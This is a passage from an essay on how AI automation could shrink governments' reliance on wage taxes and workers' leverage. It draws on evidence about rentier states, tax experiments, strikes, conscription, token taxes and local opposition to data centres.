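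The example shows that the bargain favours people whose wealth is easy to move. It helps most wage earners much less, because they can't easily emigrate or hide pay that their employers report to the tax office. Workers may therefore have less influence as taxpayers than their large share of the tax bill suggests, and less to lose if that share shrinks. But a government that taxes wages also collects more when wages rise, which is why Drago and Laine expect it to build schools. That incentive doesn't depend on workers making threats.

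With AI, the owners of computing power could be in the merchants' position. They can't move a finished data centre, but they can decide where to build the next one, and they can move their profits. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, note that multinational technology companies avoid tax by transferring software and other intangible property to affiliates in low-tax countries. A government that needed these companies' money would still have to bargain with its taxpayers, but with far fewer of them. Bates and Lien intended their model to explain how particular parts of the private sector can gain control over public policy, so it fits this outcome as well as it fits the growth of parliaments.

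Some historians of the English parliament think this account gets the order of events wrong. A Scholars Strategy Network briefing argues that England became a constitutional state because its government was strong enough to demand large contributions from its most privileged subjects, including forced loans that it often did not fully repay. According to the briefing, countries that cannot tax their richest citizens undermine the foundations of democracy. If so, a government that collected a lot of money from AI companies might be politically healthier than one that had to ask for the companies' consent.

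### Whether taxation makes people demand more

Ross tested the effect of taxation in the same 2001 article in which he found oil-reliant countries to be less democratic. Using data from 104 countries, he added to his model the share of government revenue that came from taxes on goods, services, income, profits and capital gains. A tax share 10 percentage points higher was associated with a democracy score about 0.2 points higher on his 10-point scale. Accounting for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, so low taxation might explain roughly that portion of the effect.

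The association was also short-lived. It disappeared when Ross used tax figures from two or three years earlier instead of one, and he concluded that people react to higher taxes straight away or not at all. That seems more like brief anger than a lasting bargain. His measure also combines taxes on company profits with taxes on wages. A government funded by taxes from three AI companies would score as highly as one funded by taxes from millions of workers, so his test can't show whether it matters who pays.

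Ross considered whether democracy might instead affect taxes. He thought this would make the link between the two look weaker than it is, since elected governments should avoid unpopular taxes. But elected governments may also find it easier to collect taxes because people trust them more, and the link would then partly reflect democracy's effect on taxes.

Specialists on the Middle East disagree about whether taxes have had this effect there. John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, accepted that harsh taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but found "no translation of tax burden into pressures for democratization." Ross also cites evidence on the other side. Jill Crystal found that the discovery of oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants. Laurie Brand found that Jordanians pressed harder for representation after foreign aid and money sent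 home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s. Waterbury's objection is still serious, because a revolt can lower taxes without changing who rules.

Since governments don't choose their taxes at random, experiments are a better guide to cause and effect. Paler (2013, *Keeping the Public Purse*) ran one with 1,863 adults in Blora, a district of Indonesia that gets most of its revenue from the central government and expected a large income from oil. Canvassers paid one group 10,000 rupiah (about $1) for taking part and told them that most of the district's money came from windfalls such as transfers and oil. They paid the other group 14,000 rupiah, took back 4,000 as a pretend tax so that both groups kept the same amount, and showed them a version of the budget that emphasised taxes.

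The pretend tax increased the share of people willing to monitor the district's budget by 5 percentage points. Everyone also received a postcard for telling the government that they were satisfied or that it should do better, and had to walk about ten minutes to post it. The tax increased the share who sent a complaint by 6 points, but the overall share who sent a postcard did not rise. Paler's fuller account, *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (2012), attributes the effects to people's beliefs about where the district's money came from. Those who thought taxes supplied more of it felt more strongly that the budget belonged to citizens.

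These effects of a 40-cent tax are small, and Paler measured them within about a day. Nearly all the households had already paid a real tax in the past year, so the experiment mainly changed how people thought about the budget. According to FORRT's page on *Keeping the Public Purse*, other researchers reran the analysis with Paler's data and code and reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked.

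Paler also told some people how the district spent its money, including that only about 30% went on programmes and services for citizens. People in the windfall group were less inclined to look for this information themselves, but once they had it, they objected to misspending as much as people in the tax group did. If the same were true of AI revenue, newspapers and auditors could replace some of the scrutiny that disappeared with income tax.

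Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* studies a 2016 property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government sent collectors from door to door to register property owners and ask them for the tax. It chose at random which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods they would visit. In those neighbourhoods, 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% in the rest.

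People in the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit a written evaluation of the government, an increase of 31% (from roughly 16% to 21%). Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time, so it required more commitment than answering a survey. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the tax collection and saw no sign that the effect was fading.

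People who paid were no more likely to participate than those who did not. Registered taxpayers were more likely to participate, especially those who had not paid. Weigel thinks this best fits the idea of a bargain, because people who had not yet paid could still offer to pay. One resident asked "so why should we pay?" when complaining about erosion in the neighbourhood.

Most residents had never faced such a tax before, so, as the research centre ICTD points out, the study can't show whether the effect would wear off as people got used to paying. A British or American worker who has paid income tax for thirty years may not react the same way.

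Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, has evidence from Colombia that governments behave better when they rely on taxes, which neither experiment shows. Colombian towns receive property tax and, if they produce oil, a share of the royalties. Property tax revenue jumps when a national agency updates a town's property values, and local politicians have little influence over when that happens. Royalties rise and fall with the world oil price. Martínez used these changes to compare what towns did with each kind of revenue between 2005 and 2011.

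Extra property tax revenue improved services such as schooling and water supply at least ten times as much as an equal amount of oil royalties. The royalties had almost no effect, even though the law required towns to spend them on education, health and water until they met certain targets. Higher royalties also made it more likely that a watchdog would prosecute the mayor and senior officials, find them guilty and remove them from office.

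The evidence that citizens caused this difference is weaker. Protests about public services seemed to become more common when property tax rose and less common when royalties rose, but the difference was not statistically significant. Martínez notes that voters might also know more about revenue that comes from their own taxes. He cites a similar result from Brazil, where towns that joined a programme to improve tax collection built better school facilities, while larger transfers from the central government had no such effect.

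A study of Norwegian towns that Martínez also cites found the opposite. Extra income from hydroelectric power made public spending less efficient, but by less than extra income from other sources did. Norway is the only rich, long-established democracy among these countries, so this may be the most relevant of the local studies for predicting what AI revenue would do in Europe or the United States.

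The Congolese and Colombian studies measure what happens when people start paying a tax or pay more of it. AI would instead reduce taxes that people have paid for generations, which may not have the opposite effect. People who have learned to expect good schools and honest officials might keep demanding them after they stop paying.

The evidence is also mixed on whether governments with a new source of income choose to tax people less. Castaneda found that after a legal change redistributed royalties among Colombian towns, those that gained royalties collected less tax and those that lost them collected more. But *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* found that Indonesian districts with new resource income spent more without lowering local taxes. Governments may have less choice with AI, because revenue from wage taxes would fall along with wages.

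### A budget that relies less on wages

Irwin and colleagues describe taxes on labour as the largest source of government revenue. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine report that taxes on company profits supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. The table shows a government that starts with that share and keeps its total revenue at $100. The other starting amounts are illustrative round numbers. Wage taxes include income tax and payroll contributions.

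| Source of revenue | Now | Wage taxes halve | Wage taxes disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $50 | $25 | $0 |
| Consumption | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Company profits | $11.50 | $36.50 | $61.50 |
| Property and other | $8.50 | $8.50 | $8.50 |

Drago and Laine say that Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, Saudi Arabia gets about 75% from oil, and the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining. If wage taxes halved, this government would rely on company profits more than Norway relies on oil. If wage taxes disappeared, it would still rely on profits less than Saudi Arabia relies on oil, because people would still pay tax on what they bought.

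Some of the $36.50 would come from outside the AI sector. Banks, supermarkets and drug companies also pay tax on profits, and they would pay more if they used AI to cut their wage bills. If AI companies supplied only the additional $25, the government would rely on them for a quarter of its revenue. If competition kept AI companies' profits low, the government might get most of the $25 from thousands of other businesses.

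Filling the gap would also be difficult. Suppose the economy is worth $300 and workers receive 60% of it, or $180. Wage taxes of $50 then take about 28% of what workers earn, while profit taxes take less than 10% of the $120 that goes to owners. If workers' share falls to 30% and tax rates stay the same, wage taxes fall to $25 but profit taxes rise only to about $20, leaving the government $16 short. To make that up, it would have to raise its tax on owners' income from under 10% to about 17%, when those owners had become much richer and could threaten to invest elsewhere.

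It could try raising taxes on the remaining wages instead. Irwin and colleagues reproduce a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can collect from labour:

maximum wage taxes ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners, so 1 − α is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of GDP when workers receive 60% of income, 26% when they receive 30%, and 5% when they receive 5%. The government in the example currently collects about 17% of GDP from wages. If the labour share halved, it could still collect that much, but only by doubling workers' tax rate to about 56%, which voters would probably refuse. If the labour share fell very low, no tax rate would raise that much.

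### Whether the revenue mix is a useful warning

Drago and Laine suggest watching government revenue for signs of the intelligence curse. They write that the curse is taking hold when the revenue of ordinary rich countries looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo than like the present OECD average.

Their own examples are a problem for this test. Norway and Congo get a similar share of revenue from natural resources, but Norway is a stable democracy with excellent public services and Congo is one of the poorest countries in the world. A government could pass the 30% mark and end up like either of them. The Saudi figure is more alarming, but a country would reach it only after losing nearly all its wage taxes and a good part of its consumption taxes.

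The warning could also fail to appear when it should. If a government borrowed to replace lost wage taxes, or gave people money and then taxed their spending, profits might remain a small part of its revenue even though few people earned a living. Because a government's accounts change only after wages and profits do, the owners of AI companies could already have a great deal of influence by the time anyone noticed.

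The US government does not currently depend on AI companies for its revenue. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the AI sector produced about 0.8% of GDP in 2025, so the government could not fund itself even by taking all of the sector's output. The number of taxpayers who would have to leave or stop paying before the government ran short of money might be a more informative measure than the share of revenue from profits. That number is in the millions in a country that taxes wages, but it could be two or three firms in a country that depended on AI companies.

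### Consumption taxes paid out of government money

Korinek and Lockwood recommend that governments rely mainly on consumption taxes as labour's share of income falls. Their reasons are economic. Unlike a tax on capital, a consumption tax does not discourage people from saving or companies from investing in AI. It would also seem to keep ordinary people paying taxes, since everyone has to buy food and clothes.

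A sales tax may not make a government rely on its citizens for revenue if their income comes from the government. Suppose the government pays everyone $20,000 a year, and nobody has any other income. With a 25% sales tax, a person who spends the whole payment gets goods worth $16,000 and pays $4,000 in tax. Paying everyone $16,000 and charging no tax would differ only in the paperwork. Either way, the government has to get the $16,000 from somebody else, most likely the owners of AI and other capital.

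These people would have no fiscal leverage. If they refused to spend, the government would lose $4,000 in tax from each of them, but it could respond by withholding the next $20,000. In Weigel's account, the residents of Kananga could demand better roads because the government wanted money they already had, whereas people who live on government payments get their money from the government.

The tax might still affect how people think about government. Paler's participants became more interested in the budget even though they had received the money from the canvassers only minutes before handing part of it back. However, they had earned it by giving up their time, and Paler first asked them to plan how they would spend it so that it would feel like their own. People may care less about a tax on money they did nothing to earn. Even if they cared as much as before, they would have a reason to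 complain about waste but no payment to refuse.

Few countries would be in this extreme position soon. As long as most people have wages, savings or pensions, a consumption tax still takes money from them. It also taxes owners, who would be spending more. A government that wanted to remain dependent on a wide range of people could therefore use consumption taxes during a long transition, but these would work less well as more people relied on government payments.

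### Taxing AI itself

Another response is to tax the use of AI. In March 2026, Irwin and colleagues proposed a token tax, a surcharge that AI companies would pay when customers use their models. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and companies usually charge by the token. With a 10% tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents.

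The country where the customer lives would collect the money, wherever the data centre was. This would help countries like Britain, whose residents buy AI mainly from American companies. Moving the computers would not avoid the tax.

Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check AI companies' token counts, because AI companies would have an incentive to underreport them. An AI company could count the same text in a way that gives fewer tokens, or hide tokens that a model uses while working out an answer. If a check failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use, an idea borrowed from Norway's oil tax. As a last resort, auditors could inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet solved the technical problems with the first two methods, so for now the government would need the most intrusive one.

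A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would be even harder to tax, because there is no sale to record. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do with tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries, such as the European Union, could resist this pressure better than one country alone.

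A more basic weakness is that the tax would apply only to final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. A household would pay it on a chatbot subscription, but a business would not pay it on the AI it uses to make its products. An insurer that replaced 500 clerks with software would owe nothing. The proposal would therefore do little to remove the tax advantage of software over workers, which Irwin and colleagues give as the main reason for taxing automation.

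A tax on AI would also raise very little at first. A 10% tax on the entire American AI sector, including its sales to businesses, would have raised about $25 billion in 2025, or 0.08% of GDP. The government in the earlier example needs to replace revenue worth about 8% of GDP, a hundred times as much. Even if AI grew to a third of the economy, the tax would cover less than half of the gap.

Falling prices would make this worse. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing a percentage of the bill, so the tax on a given task would fall with its price. They argue that a token tax is steadier than a tax on computing because a model that becomes more efficient still produces the same number of tokens, but this is true only of a fixed charge per token. If the cost of a given task fell 13-fold in a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate it has been, the tax on work that now costs $100 would fall from $10 to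 about 77 cents. Revenue would stay the same only if customers bought 13 times as much work.

If a government did raise a large sum this way, it would depend on AI even more. Irwin and colleagues accept that states which live on taxes from AI lose their reason to look after citizens, and they want such taxes in place before that happens. But passing the tax early does not remove the problem, because a finance ministry that received a third of its money from AI would gain whenever people used more of it and lose money if it limited automation to protect jobs. It would also have to be careful with companies that could cut its revenue by leaving the country.

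Leaving AI untaxed would not avoid this dependence. The owners could keep more of the same income, while the government would have less money for schools, pensions or enforcing the law against them. A broad tax on profits may be safer than a tax on AI companies alone, because thousands of the businesses that use AI would pay it, and none of them could cause a budget crisis by leaving.

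## What workers and citizens can withhold

A government that no longer needed most people's taxes might still need their work, and so might the owners of AI companies. Workers use this dependence most directly when they strike. What a strike can win depends on which work stops, who is hurt by the stoppage and how quickly the employer can find replacements.

Suppose a city's museum guides and refuse collectors both stop work. The museums close, few people suffer, and the city saves on wages. Uncollected rubbish bothers everyone within days, so the mayor has to settle or replace the collectors. If replacements take a month to hire and train, the collectors have about a month of leverage. They would have almost none if the city could immediately use machines to drive the trucks and lift the bins.

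### Coal and oil

Coal once gave an unusually large number of people this kind of leverage. Mitchell (2009) argues in *Carbon democracy* that coal helped bring mass democracy to industrial countries because so many workers had to handle it. By the end of the nineteenth century, factories, railways and power stations depended on coal from a few regions. Miners dug it, and railwaymen and dockers moved it along a small number of routes, so a strike at any of these chokepoints could cut off a city's coal. Miners also worked in pairs underground with little supervision, and often struck to defend that independence. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries.

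Some of these strikes changed government policy. After a wave of strikes in Germany in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II abandoned Bismarck's hard line and supported labour reforms. In Mitchell's account, the threat of stoppages in coal and transport helped push owners to accept universal suffrage and welfare programmes, which they hoped would weaken the labour movement.

Oil takes fewer workers to produce than coal for the same amount of energy, because underground pressure brings it to the surface. Those workers stay above ground, where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines do much of the work of railwaymen, and a tanker can change course at sea, so a buyer who loses one supplier to a strike can turn to another. Mitchell reports that after the Second World War, American planners helped switch Europe from coal to Middle Eastern oil partly to weaken its miners.

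Mitchell acknowledges that oil workers could still cause serious trouble. In 1948, strikers in Iraq shut down K3, a pumping station that supplied fuel to other stations on the pipeline. They held it for two weeks, until the company surrounded them with machine guns and cut off their food. In 1936, replacement workers had defeated a strike at the port, railway and oil refinery in Haifa. Naval engineers kept the trains running for the British, and Jewish workers took over at the port and refinery.

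The Iranian strikes of 1978 are a bigger problem for Mitchell's argument. According to Jafari, in *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*, the oil industry employed about 2.3% of Iran's 3.54 million workers, or 4.5% (about 160,000 people) including subcontractors' staff. Before oil workers began to strike that September, Iran produced five to six million barrels a day. By early January it was producing roughly 250,000, about a quarter of what the country needed for its own use in winter. The government lost export revenue, and its ministries and army ran short of fuel. When officials threatened to dismiss strikers, more than 6,000 oil workers resigned. The Shah left the country that month, and the monarchy fell in February.

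*Linkages of oil and politics* (2019) uses these strikes to dispute the idea that oil's physical properties prevent workers from organising. The strikes also suggest that a workforce's position in the economy matters more than its size, since Iran depended so heavily on oil that a twentieth of its workers could paralyse the state.

However, the strikers did not get to choose the undemocratic government that followed. In late December, Ayatollah Khomeini set up a committee to coordinate the strikes, and within a month it was supervising almost the whole oil industry. Jafari thinks the committee could do this partly because the oil workers had strike committees at each site but no strong national organisation of their own.

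The history of oil states also fits Mitchell's account imperfectly. Andersen and Ross found no harm to democracy from oil before 1980, though the industry needed few workers then too. Ross also found that farm exports, which employ many people, did no harm, but few farm workers could stop a country's economy as miners could.

### Industrial workers and democracy

Statistical studies of many countries give Mitchell's broader claim more support. Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, recorded which social group dominated each major protest movement against a government between 1900 and 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers led to democracy more often than any others. The evidence for urban middle-class movements was weaker, and peasant movements rarely succeeded. Adaner Usmani, summarising his own research in *Democracy and the Class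 Struggle* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2019), reports that countries tended to become more democratic as more of their working-age population took jobs in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport.

Neither result proves that the power to stop production was the cause. Industrial workers may join a protest when they can see that a government is already weak. Dahlum and colleagues also give credit to unions, social democratic parties and international labour networks, which help people coordinate whether or not they strike. Usmani counts jobs, and a country with many factory workers differs from a farming country in many other ways.

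Education may matter too. Kurzman and Leahey (2011), in *Intellectuals and Democratization*, found that countries where more adults had higher education made larger moves towards democracy between 1989 and 1996. The study's proxies for the size of the working and middle classes also predicted such moves. Most graduates can't stop a railway by striking, so their influence presumably came from other activities, such as organising or persuading people. If so, they could keep some of it after losing their jobs.

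The early history of democracy is less favourable to the argument. In *Labor and Democratization*, Collier and Mahoney (1995) examined eleven countries in Europe and Latin America that became democracies between 1848 and 1931. Switzerland did so before it had any industrial labour organisations. Italy's prime minister gave workers the vote to win support for a war in Libya. Collier and Mahoney conclude that in many of these countries, competition between elites mattered more than pressure from workers. They find a larger role for labour in seven countries that became democracies after 1974, including Spain, Brazil and Chile, where workers openly demanded democracy and their protests sometimes made the country hard to govern.

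Other researchers think people without the vote did force governments to grant it. *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), a study of voting rights around the world, concludes that poorer classes generally fought for their place in representative institutions. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, found that European countries were more likely to extend the vote when revolutionary events nearby made a revolution at home seem more likely.

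Unlike a refusal to work, a threat of revolution does not depend on people having jobs. Automation alone would therefore not remove it, although automated policing might. If fear of revolution explains most of the spread of voting rights, workers' ability to withhold labor mattered less than the argument about AI assumes.

### Mass armies

States that fought with mass armies also needed ordinary men as soldiers. Conscription forces people to serve for little or no pay, and a government may have to offer them something in return for it to seem legitimate. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tests whether governments offered the vote. Its data cover countries where some men still could not vote, from the early nineteenth century onwards, and include 47 occasions when a country extended the vote to more men.

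| | Chance in a given year that more men get the vote |
|---|---|
| No conscription, at peace or at war | About 1.5% |
| Conscription, at peace | 2.3% |
| Conscription, at war | 11.9% |

These estimates account for income, urbanisation, inequality and dependence on oil and minerals. Conscription did not make it more likely that women alone would get the vote. The theory predicts this, because very few countries conscripted women. Ingesson and colleagues also expected that if rulers mainly feared armed men coming home, conscription would lead to broader democratic reforms after a war. They found no such effect, so the vote looks more like a reward for service than a response to the threat of revolt.

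Their other results limit how much conscription can explain. It had no effect on whether a dictatorship became a democracy, and it did not protect democracies from coups or other breakdowns. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and Americans still have the vote half a century later. If Holmes is right that rights become favours once rulers stop needing soldiers, losing the vote can take longer than that.

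Mass armies may have done more to change taxes. In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, Scheve and Stasavage collected two centuries of tax rates from twenty countries. Top income tax rates never exceeded 10% before 1914, according to *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. In countries that raised mass armies for the First World War, some went above 70%. Scheve and Stasavage explain this increase as compensation. Governments conscripted men but not money, and owners of capital profited from wartime demand, so voters came to think that the rich should pay more. Their 2012 paper, *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, found very strong evidence that mass mobilisation also raised inheritance taxes, and little evidence that extending the vote did.

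Wars are also expensive, and governments may simply have taken money from those who had it. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, points out that some countries' war debts exceeded 150% of GDP and that comparisons between countries cannot separate the effect of debt from that of concerns about fairness. Tchaouchev therefore compared English and Welsh constituencies, which shared the same national debt but lost different shares of their conscripts. For each extra percentage point of conscripts who died, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote between 1918 and 1935. MPs from constituencies with heavy losses, especially Conservatives, were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes.

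This is good evidence that sacrifice in war changed tax policy through elections, but not that sacrifice always helps the left. Tchaouchev cites a German study that found more support for the extreme right in places with more war deaths. Dorr and Shin add in *War, inequality, and taxation* (2020) that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the resources to prevent it. A country whose AI owners had become enormously wealthy might therefore fail to tax them even after a mass war.

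The British voters had also finished fighting by the time they voted for higher taxes, so they were not threatening to withhold anything. They had a claim that other people accepted as fair. Scheve and Stasavage doubt that future wars will give rise to such claims, because precision weapons and drones have made mass armies unnecessary. People who lost their jobs to AI could make a different claim, for example that the government had favoured AI companies at their expense, but they would have to persuade voters without appealing to wartime sacrifice.

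### The cost of a strike when machines do most of the work

Past strikes took place in economies that could produce very little without people. A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, gives an idea of how AI could change that. Suppose output depends on the amount of AI, A, and the amount of labour, L, with the same kind of constant elasticity of substitution as in the earlier calculation of AI's share of spending. If the elasticity is 2, then:

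output = (a√A + b√L)²

Here a and b are constants. If each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, AI's share of income is x = a√A ÷ (a√A + b√L). When every worker strikes, L falls to zero and output falls to (a√A)², which is x² times its former level. The table shows how much output is lost when all workers strike and when half do. The last column gives the loss when half strike and the elasticity is 0.5.

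| AI's share of income | Everyone strikes, elasticity 2 | Half strike, elasticity 2 | Half strike, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 84% | 32% | 38% |
| 60% | 64% | 22% | 29% |
| 90% | 19% | 6% | 9% |

If the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour is below 1, a total strike stops all production, even when AI earns 90% of income. But nobody has ever organised a total strike, and at that income share a strike by half the workforce would reduce output by only 9%. The idea that people keep their leverage as long as AI can't do everything therefore depends on nearly all workers, or those in critical jobs, acting together.

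Owners would lose less than the economy as a whole, because they would not have to pay the strikers. With an elasticity of 2 and AI earning 40% of income, a total strike reduces the owners' income from 40% of normal output to 16%, a loss of 60%. If AI earns 90%, their income falls from 90% to 81%, a loss of 10%. The strikers lose all their wages in both cases, so owners who lose only 10% of their income can probably hold out longer than they can.

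The calculation treats all workers as interchangeable, although the oil workers in Iran did far more damage than an equal number of shopkeepers could have done. It also leaves out how a strike's effect changes over time. A power station with three months of coal in its yard can keep running that long during a miners' strike, and a firm that can't automate a job this week may manage it within a year. A long strike could speed up automation by giving the firm a reason to pay for it.

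### Workers who would stay hard to replace

Some workers could become more important as AI spreads, at least for a while. Electricians and other builders could delay new data centres by striking, and delay is expensive when chips quickly become obsolete. If a company has bought $10 billion worth of chips that will be out of date in two and a half years, each month they sit in a warehouse because the wiring is unfinished wastes about $330 million. But existing data centres would keep running during the strike, so it would do little for a clerk whom AI had already replaced.

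Chip workers are in a position more like that of coal miners, because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's DRAM memory chips and AI companies couldn't quickly find another supplier. In September 2025 the union at SK Hynix won an agreement to share 10% of the company's operating profit among the staff as bonuses. Those workers gained a lot, but the agreement gave nothing to people elsewhere whose jobs AI threatened.

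AI engineers are few, highly paid and hard to replace, at least until AI can do their research. They have already used the leverage this gives them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google decided not to renew it. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days. Of these two protests, only Google's was about public policy. Many AI engineers also own shares in their employers, so they would lose money if governments taxed AI heavily.

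There are far more care workers, and they have more in common with the average voter. Their work is hard to automate because it is physical and many patients want a person to do it. But a strike by nurses hurts patients first and costs the owners of AI companies almost nothing. Such a strike puts pressure on a government mainly because patients and their families vote.

Workers in strong positions could use their leverage to help everyone else, as coal miners sometimes did when they allied with railwaymen and dockers. American law makes this difficult because since 1947 it has banned most strikes that put pressure on a company other than the strikers' own employer. Electricians, for example, could not lawfully support an insurer's clerks by refusing to wire a data centre. Swedish law allows such strikes, and dockers, electricians and postal workers there supported mechanics who went on strike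 against Tesla in October 2023. Two years later, the company still hadn't signed an agreement with the union.

Unions have had more success in protecting their own members from automation. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and the following February ratified a six-year contract that raised their pay by 62% and kept a ban on fully automated equipment. Ports are chokepoints, much like the old coal railways, and the dockworkers could shut them down before anyone had installed the machines that might replace the workers.

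Video game performers struck for almost eleven months over AI. In July 2025 their union, SAG-AFTRA, ratified a contract that requires companies to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica of them. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, so that companies cannot use their replicas to make new material. Without that clause, a studio could use strikers' replicas to replace them. The clause does not help if a studio can make an equally good voice that isn't based on any one performer.

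These contracts last only a few years, and unions will have to renew them when the machines are better. The best time for workers to bargain is probably while employers still need them, for terms that will still hold when employers no longer do, such as shares in the company or laws that cover everyone.

### Land, water and permits

Citizens can also withhold things unrelated to their jobs, such as permission to build data centres, which need land, electricity, water and usually a local permit. Holmes calls this permission one of the last forms of leverage for people who neither own AI systems nor work on them.

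Most Americans seem willing to refuse AI data centres in their area. In a March 2026 survey reported in Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% opposed building one, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Half of the data centre opponents mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most supporters hoped for jobs or other economic benefits.

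Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports opposition at 61% in June and July, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. Annenberg asked about new data centres in general, which may explain why its March figure was so much lower than Gallup's.

Opposition to data centres delayed or blocked at least 75 American projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch estimate reported by Fortune (2026). Dozens of local governments have passed temporary bans, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Gallup poll finds strong opposition to local data centers* (2026). The $130 billion is more than a sixth of what the four largest cloud companies planned to invest that year, but companies spread a project's cost over several years. They may also still build many of these data centres later or elsewhere.

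The main weakness of local refusal is that companies can build elsewhere. A company that can't build a data centre in one county can offer jobs and tax revenue to the next, and for many uses, customers won't notice whether a model runs in Virginia or Texas. Counties would have much more leverage if many of them refused together, but each would be tempted to accept a good offer. Refusal also works best before construction. Once a data centre is running, residents can raise its taxes or electricity rates, but they can't easily withdraw the permit.

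Local people may bargain only for themselves too. A county could demand lower electricity bills or a new school in return for its consent, and a company might readily agree. If the company built a $5 billion data centre and gave each of 20,000 households $1,000 a year, it would pay them $20 million annually, or 0.4% of the construction cost. The deal would help those households but not displaced workers in the rest of the country. But Fortune cites a report that just 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, so state and national politicians could also win votes by imposing conditions on the industry.

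National governments can override local refusal to host data centres. Holmes lists three ways the US government could do this. It could use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation. Congress could pass a law replacing local rules on where companies may build. The government could also use emergency powers over the electricity grid. President Trump has already accused communities that block data centres of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

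Using these powers would be unpopular in much of the country, which may deter politicians who have to win elections. Council members likewise refuse permits largely because residents can vote them out. The ability to withhold permission for data centres can therefore replace some of the leverage people lose at work, but only while voters can still remove officials from office.

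## Welfare, patronage and repression

Rulers who never face voters may still treat their citizens well. Rulers with a large oil income can spend it on schools, clinics and public jobs, spend it on soldiers and police, or keep it for themselves and a few allies. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) contrasts two predictions about this choice. Beblawi, Luciani and others who wrote about rentier states expected rulers to keep the public quiet with generous services. Economists who built formal models of oil-rich autocracies expected rulers to neglect their citizens, because a ruler paid by foreign oil buyers gains little from a healthy workforce, and educated people are better at organising against him.

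### Why elites make concessions

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed the best-known model of this choice. In it, a rich elite governs a poor majority who cannot vote but can sometimes threaten a revolution. The elite can repress the majority, pay them or give them the vote. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that Western elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century to prevent unrest and revolution.

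*A Theory of Political Transitions* explains why an elite facing revolution may give the poor the vote, even though paying them would seem easier. The threat of revolution is often temporary and tends to be greatest during a crisis, so the elite can stop paying once the crisis has passed. The poor know this and don't trust a promise of future payments. The vote is more credible because it lets them set taxes themselves in later years.

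For example, suppose a revolution would leave the poor $20 billion a year better off, even after the damage it caused, and the elite can afford to pay them at most $50 billion a year. If the poor can threaten a revolution in only one year out of ten, they can expect payments only in those years, which would average at most $5 billion a year. They would do better to revolt, so the elite may have to give them the vote to prevent it. If the poor could threaten a revolution every other year, payments could average $25 billion a year, and the elite could stay in power by paying them without extending the vote.

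*Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2005), by Acemoglu and Robinson, states that elites may have to create democracy when repression is costly enough and nobody believes their promises. Suppose the vote would bring the poor $25 billion a year. The elite would extend the vote if a security force strong enough to defeat any revolt cost $40 billion a year, but not if it cost $10 billion.

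Aidt and Jensen found that revolutions nearby made European countries more likely to extend the vote, which supports this model. But Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* quotes the objection that most countries also had large demonstrations that led to no obvious reform. The model can explain those cases, since an elite may think the demonstrators are too weak to win, but that makes the model hard to test without knowing what the elite thought at the time.

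### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Eibl and Hertog used British diplomats' unusually detailed records of the Omani rulers' thinking to explain why Oman's people fared much better than Equatorial Guinea's. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 a head in resource rents between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country throughout that period. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan average of 89. A small circle around the president controlled the oil money there, and the state did little beyond running the security services.

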